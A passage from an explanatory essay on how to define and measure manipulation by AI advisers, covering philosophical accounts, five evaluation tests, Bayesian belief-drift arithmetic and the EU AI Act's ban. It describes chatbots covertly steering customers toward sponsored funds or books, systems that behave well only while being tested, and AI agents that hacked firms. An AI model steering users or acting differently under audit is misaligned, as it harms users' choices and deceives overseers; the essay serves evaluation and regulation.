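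Some of what good doctors do is harder to classify. There is evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. Both statements are true, but a surgeon who always uses the first one shifts decisions toward surgery. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation (Robert Noggle, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026).

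An airline has to put some flight at the top of the screen, but that does not entitle it to choose its own. Noggle gives the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. The same reasoning answers the common defence that the surgeon has to mention one of the figures first.

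### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion openly offers reasons or incentives, and coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option. In both cases the person understands what is happening, whereas a manipulated person does not, usually because the manipulator exploits a weakness in how people decide, such as anchoring or a guilty conscience. A manipulator can do this without saying anything false.

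Susser and colleagues illustrate the difference between temptation and manipulation with a woman who loves martinis but agrees that she shouldn't drink. If her friends put fine martinis in front of her, they tempt her but don't manipulate her, because she sees what they are doing and can allow for it. Other friends, who know that she worries about her weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, without telling her why. She decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even though she would agree that the decision was a good one.

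The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is hard to define. For example, a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets does not explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that smokers correctly assume that health officials want them to stop. If the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to turn smokers into drinkers, that assumption would be false and the influence would be hidden. By that standard, the opioid maker's influence on Practice Fusion's pain alert was hidden, since doctors could reasonably assume that a clinical prompt was there for their patients' benefit.

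Nagging is the hardest case for this account to explain. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, yet people ordinarily call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative. Susser and colleagues answer that a person who cannot resist open pressure has been coerced, and one who could have resisted has only acted on bad reasons. This answer is consistent, but it leaves out conduct that matters in advice systems. A chatbot that asks "are you sure?" five times before it lets a customer choose another bank's fund is open about its aim, but few people would call its methods fair.

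### Damage to reasoning

Other accounts start from the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal messages but almost nothing that a chatbot does, because chatbots give people arguments to think about. If bypassing reason means any influence that isn't rational, the idea covers far too much, including dressing well for an interview and showing drivers pictures of crashes.

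Massimo Renzo's version avoids both problems. He holds that a manipulator uses a person's reasoning to interfere intentionally with her efforts to respond to her reasons. This fits well with the example of an investor who carefully weighs the one-sided case for a worse fund. The account still has to specify which reasons count, for example whether an investor who wants to do the bank a favour is responding to a good reason or a bad one.

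Trickery accounts define manipulation more specifically, as getting someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something unimportant. The bookshop chatbot's sales pitch fits the last of these, since it was seldom false but dwelt on the sponsored book's virtues and the other books' faults. Susser and colleagues' calorie articles are a strong counterexample. They were true and relevant and led to a better decision, yet the woman might well feel manipulated if she learned why her friends had posted them.

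Trickery accounts also leave out nagging, which pressure accounts handle easily. Noggle proposes that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake. With pressure, the mistake is acting against one's own better judgment. Whether all manipulative pressure works this way is still in dispute.

### Whose interest the influence serves

Anne Barnhill adds to the trickery account the condition that the influence typically leads to a result that isn't in the person's interest. The condition appeals to evaluators because losses are easier to measure than states of mind.

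People can manipulate someone for her own good. Noggle describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend may have been right to do this, but helping her another way would have been better, which suggests that the manipulation still counted against it. An adviser's self-interest is also not enough to show that influence is manipulative. In another of Susser and colleagues' examples, a car dealer's manager tells her sales team that working late in summer will earn them more commission. She gains from their longer hours, but if what she tells them is true, she has persuaded them honestly.

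Steering combines two of these ideas. It must both serve an end that isn't the person's own and use methods that would work less well if she understood them. Nagging doesn't qualify, and neither do the calorie articles if she already wanted to stop drinking. Steering is narrower than manipulation, but it covers the main worry about commercial advice.

The accounts also differ over whether manipulation requires intent. Susser and colleagues say it does, so a chatbot that favours existing policies without anyone having planned it would not be manipulating its users. Noggle considers an algorithm that tests many versions of a website and keeps whichever sells most. The algorithm may settle on tricks that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Michael Klenk's account can cover this case, because he defines manipulation as influence by someone who doesn't care whether the method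 reveals good reasons to the other person. On this definition, a company that never checked what its algorithm had learned would be responsible.

### Five tests

Barnhill has suggested that for many practical purposes, having a definition matters less than finding the specific feature that makes an influence look wrong. Evaluators can do this because each account describes something they can measure.

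**Does the push survive disclosure?** This test comes from the hidden-influence account. The evaluator tells a random half of customers who pays the adviser, for which option, and what instructions it has. If the drift is 6 points without this information and 2 points with it, two thirds of the drift depended on customers not having the information. A drift that survives disclosure may still be wrongful, since open pressure and anchoring also survive it. The label in the bookshop and the bank's vague disclosure also made little measurable difference. A drift that disappears doesn't prove steering either, because customers may reject good advice once they learn that the adviser gains from it. The evaluator can check for this by making the same disclosure about an adviser known to be giving good advice.

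**Does the person stand by the choice afterwards?** A manipulated person should object once she knows the whole story. But persuasion can also make people satisfied with their choice, as it may have done with the bookshop's readers, and people may regret following honest advice that turned out badly. One remedy is to describe the method of influence to similar people who have not had advice and ask whether they would accept it.

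**Does the advice lead to better outcomes by the person's own standard?** The evaluator records what people want before they get advice, such as low fees or easy withdrawals, and scores their choices against those preferences. Scoring is simple when one option is dominated, meaning that another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The friend who manipulated the woman into staying away from her partner would pass this test. So would the adviser who promotes the bank's own fund among five equally suitable ones, because no customer ends up worse off.

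**Does the advice follow the deployer's interest when that interest is switched?** In this mirrored design, the researcher changes only who pays the deployer and keeps the adviser's instructions the same. Suppose 46% of customers choose the house fund when it earns the bank a commission, and 38% do when a rival fund earns it one. The bank's interest then shifts choices by 4 points in each direction. The test misses any tilt unrelated to money, such as a preference for famous brands. It also flags the open salesman, whom everyone expects to promote what he sells, so it is most informative alongside the disclosure test.

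**Would the reasons persuade equally well for the other side?** Claudia Mills observes that a manipulator treats reasons as levers, and a bad reason may work as well as a good one. To test this, the evaluator has the adviser argue for the right option to some people and for the wrong one to others, and compares

selectivity = share of doubters persuaded of the right option − share of doubters persuaded of the wrong one

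"Doubters" are people who would otherwise have chosen the opposite. A selectivity of zero means that the adviser is equally likely to win them over whether it is right or wrong. In the fund experiment, the neutral chatbot's selectivity was 65% − 46% = 19 points, so being right helped, but not much. The test doesn't work when both sides have good arguments, as in the choices Claude Code argued for with professional analysts.

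Personalised reasons could lower selectivity, because a chatbot that can make any option sound like what the listener wanted could argue for either side about equally well. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) gave 167 people an AI's advice on three tasks and varied how closely its explanations matched what each person seemed to care about. In two tasks, a closer match made people agree with the AI more. In the third, which had high stakes, it mainly raised subjective ratings. Participants broadly expected an AI to disclose this kind of tailoring.

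The tests can give conflicting results, as the table shows for four cases. "Pass" means the influence looks legitimate. Some entries are judgments rather than measurements.

| Case | Survives disclosure | Person stands by it | Better outcome | Independent of adviser's interest | Works only for the right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor urges smokers to quit | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
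| Friends secretly post calorie articles | Unclear | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Chatbot openly nags customers to buy the bank's fund | Pass | Unclear | Unclear | Fail | Fail |
| Chatbot promotes a randomly sponsored book | Mostly pass | Mostly pass | Unclear | Fail | Fail |

In the bottom row, a shop that only added a label and surveyed its customers would conclude that nothing was wrong. The problem shows up when the sponsor changes and the praise moves to a different book.

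### Why predictable movement is a warning sign

A rational person cannot expect her beliefs to move in a particular direction. If she expects to be more confident tomorrow that fund A suits her, she already has a reason to be more confident today. Her beliefs are a martingale, meaning that the average of her possible future beliefs equals her present one. *Divisible Updating*, a paper on how people revise beliefs, lists this among the properties of Bayes' theorem.

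Suppose a customer must choose between funds A and B, and thinks there is a 40% chance that A is better for her. She consults an adviser who is right 80% of the time, whichever fund is better. The adviser recommends A with a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%. If it does, her belief in A rises to 0.32 / 0.44 = 73%. If it recommends B, her belief falls to 0.08 / 0.56 = 14%. Her average belief after the advice is

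0.44 × 73% + 0.56 × 14% = 40%

Now suppose the adviser is secretly tilted toward A. It always recommends A when A is better and half the time when B is better, so it recommends A to 70% of customers like her. She still trusts it as if it were the honest adviser, so her average belief that A is better becomes 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 14% = 55%, a predictable rise of 15 points.

An honest adviser can produce the same rise if customers' initial beliefs are wrong. Suppose A is better for 83% of them, but each puts the chance at 40%. An honest adviser who is right 80% of the time will then recommend A to 70% of them, and their average belief will again reach 55%. The same may be true of the smokers' doctor if her patients underestimate the risk.

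| Adviser | A is really better for | Recommends A to | Average belief in A afterwards | A is better for this share of those told "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40% | 44% | 40% | 73% |
| Tilted | 40% | 70% | 55% | 57% |
| Honest, customers wrong at the start | 83% | 70% | 55% | 95% |

The two drifts look identical in a survey of beliefs, because it doesn't record which fund is really better. In both cases, everyone told "A" is 73% confident that A is better, which is too confident with the tilted adviser and not confident enough with the honest adviser in the bottom row. An evaluator therefore has to find out for how many people each fund really was better.

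The rule applies only to beliefs. Choices can drift even when everyone is rational and well informed. Suppose the customer knows exactly how the tilted adviser works. A recommendation of A then raises her belief in A only to 57%, and a recommendation of B lowers it to zero, so the average stays at 40%. But at 57% she chooses A. Without advice she would always have chosen B, and now she chooses A 70% of the time. She also chooses correctly 70% of the time, compared with 60% without advice and 80% with the honest adviser. Whether the tilted adviser helped or harmed her depends on whether she would otherwise have had no advice or the honest adviser.

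*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a related test that uses the size of changes in belief, whatever their direction. Movement is the sum of the squared changes. Uncertainty about a belief *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50%. For a rational person, movement and the reduction in uncertainty must be equal on average. With the honest adviser in the top row, both are 0.084. With the tilted one, movement is 0.095 and the reduction is only 0.064, so the customers' beliefs move more than what they learn justifies.

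For a single piece of advice, however, this adds little to the average shift. A few lines of algebra give

movement − reduction in uncertainty = average shift × (1 − 2 × starting belief)

Someone who starts at 50% shows no gap, however large the drift. The honest adviser in the bottom row produces the same gap as the tilted one.

The test is more useful when an evaluator surveys the same people repeatedly. Suppose someone's belief goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50% and then to 80% again. The movement is 3 × 0.09 = 0.27, but uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.16. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a rational person would rarely change her mind so much and remain so unsure. If many users of an adviser show this pattern, they are probably overreacting to each new argument, even if their beliefs show no net drift. The test requires a question with a true answer, such as which fund will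 cost less, so evaluators cannot apply it to support for basic income.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, including harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide this ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
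- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

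The law combines elements of several of the philosophical accounts. Subliminal techniques are hidden influence, deceptive ones are trickery, and the harm condition concerns the person's interests. But the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, which Susser and colleagues would call coercion. It does not require intent, and the guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or from the approval of people who rated their answers. However, a provider that has taken suitable precautions is not in breach if the manipulation is incidental.

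An evaluator would need a different kind of evidence for each element.

| Element | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Technique | The deployer's instructions, and an output audit that compares the advice with a neutral version |
| A decision people would not otherwise have made | A randomized outcome audit with an unaided or neutral baseline |
| Impaired ability to decide | Questions after the advice about the options, their costs and the adviser's interest, compared with the control group's answers |
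| Significant harm | Money lost or damage to health, for each person and in total, with separate figures for children, older people and other vulnerable groups |

The authorities can act before any damage occurs, because the guidelines accept evidence that a system is likely to distort decisions. A trial on volunteers could therefore count. The guidelines also list, as an example of deception, an AI system that learns to recognise a test and behaves well until it is over. This would cover a chatbot that steers customers more than it steers auditors.

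Harm is the hardest element to prove for a directional drift. Suppose a bank has a million customers and its adviser moves 6% of them to the house fund, which costs each of them €30 a year more than the alternative. Together, these 60,000 people lose €1.8 million a year, but nobody loses much. The guidelines take into account the number of people affected and cumulative effects, and *Recital 29* of the Act, which explains the ban, includes harms that build up over time. But under the guidelines, the effect on each individual must also be material and significant, and authorities should interpret the bans narrowly. The bank would probably escape the ban, but an adviser that moved the same number of people into pensions that cost them a third of their retirement income probably would not.

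The guidelines' usual test is the likely effect on an average member of the group, which is also hard to apply to a drift. The bank's adviser left 94 of every 100 customers' choices unchanged, so one could argue that it had no effect on the average customer. The test comes from consumer law, where courts use their own judgment and no particular percentage is required. A trial would therefore help a regulator but would not settle the case. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

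Consumer law may be the easier route. The AI Act leaves in force the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, which does not require significant harm. A regulator only has to show that a practice is likely to make an average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken. Accurate information can break the rule if its presentation is misleading, so the rule can apply to advice even when every sentence in it is true.

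The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). The first big cases concern hacking rather than steering. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. The latest addition to Article 5, which took effect on 2 December, bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A proposal closer to steering is still a draft. *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU plans to blacklist ten manipulative designs, which could spare regulators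 from proving the effect of each one.
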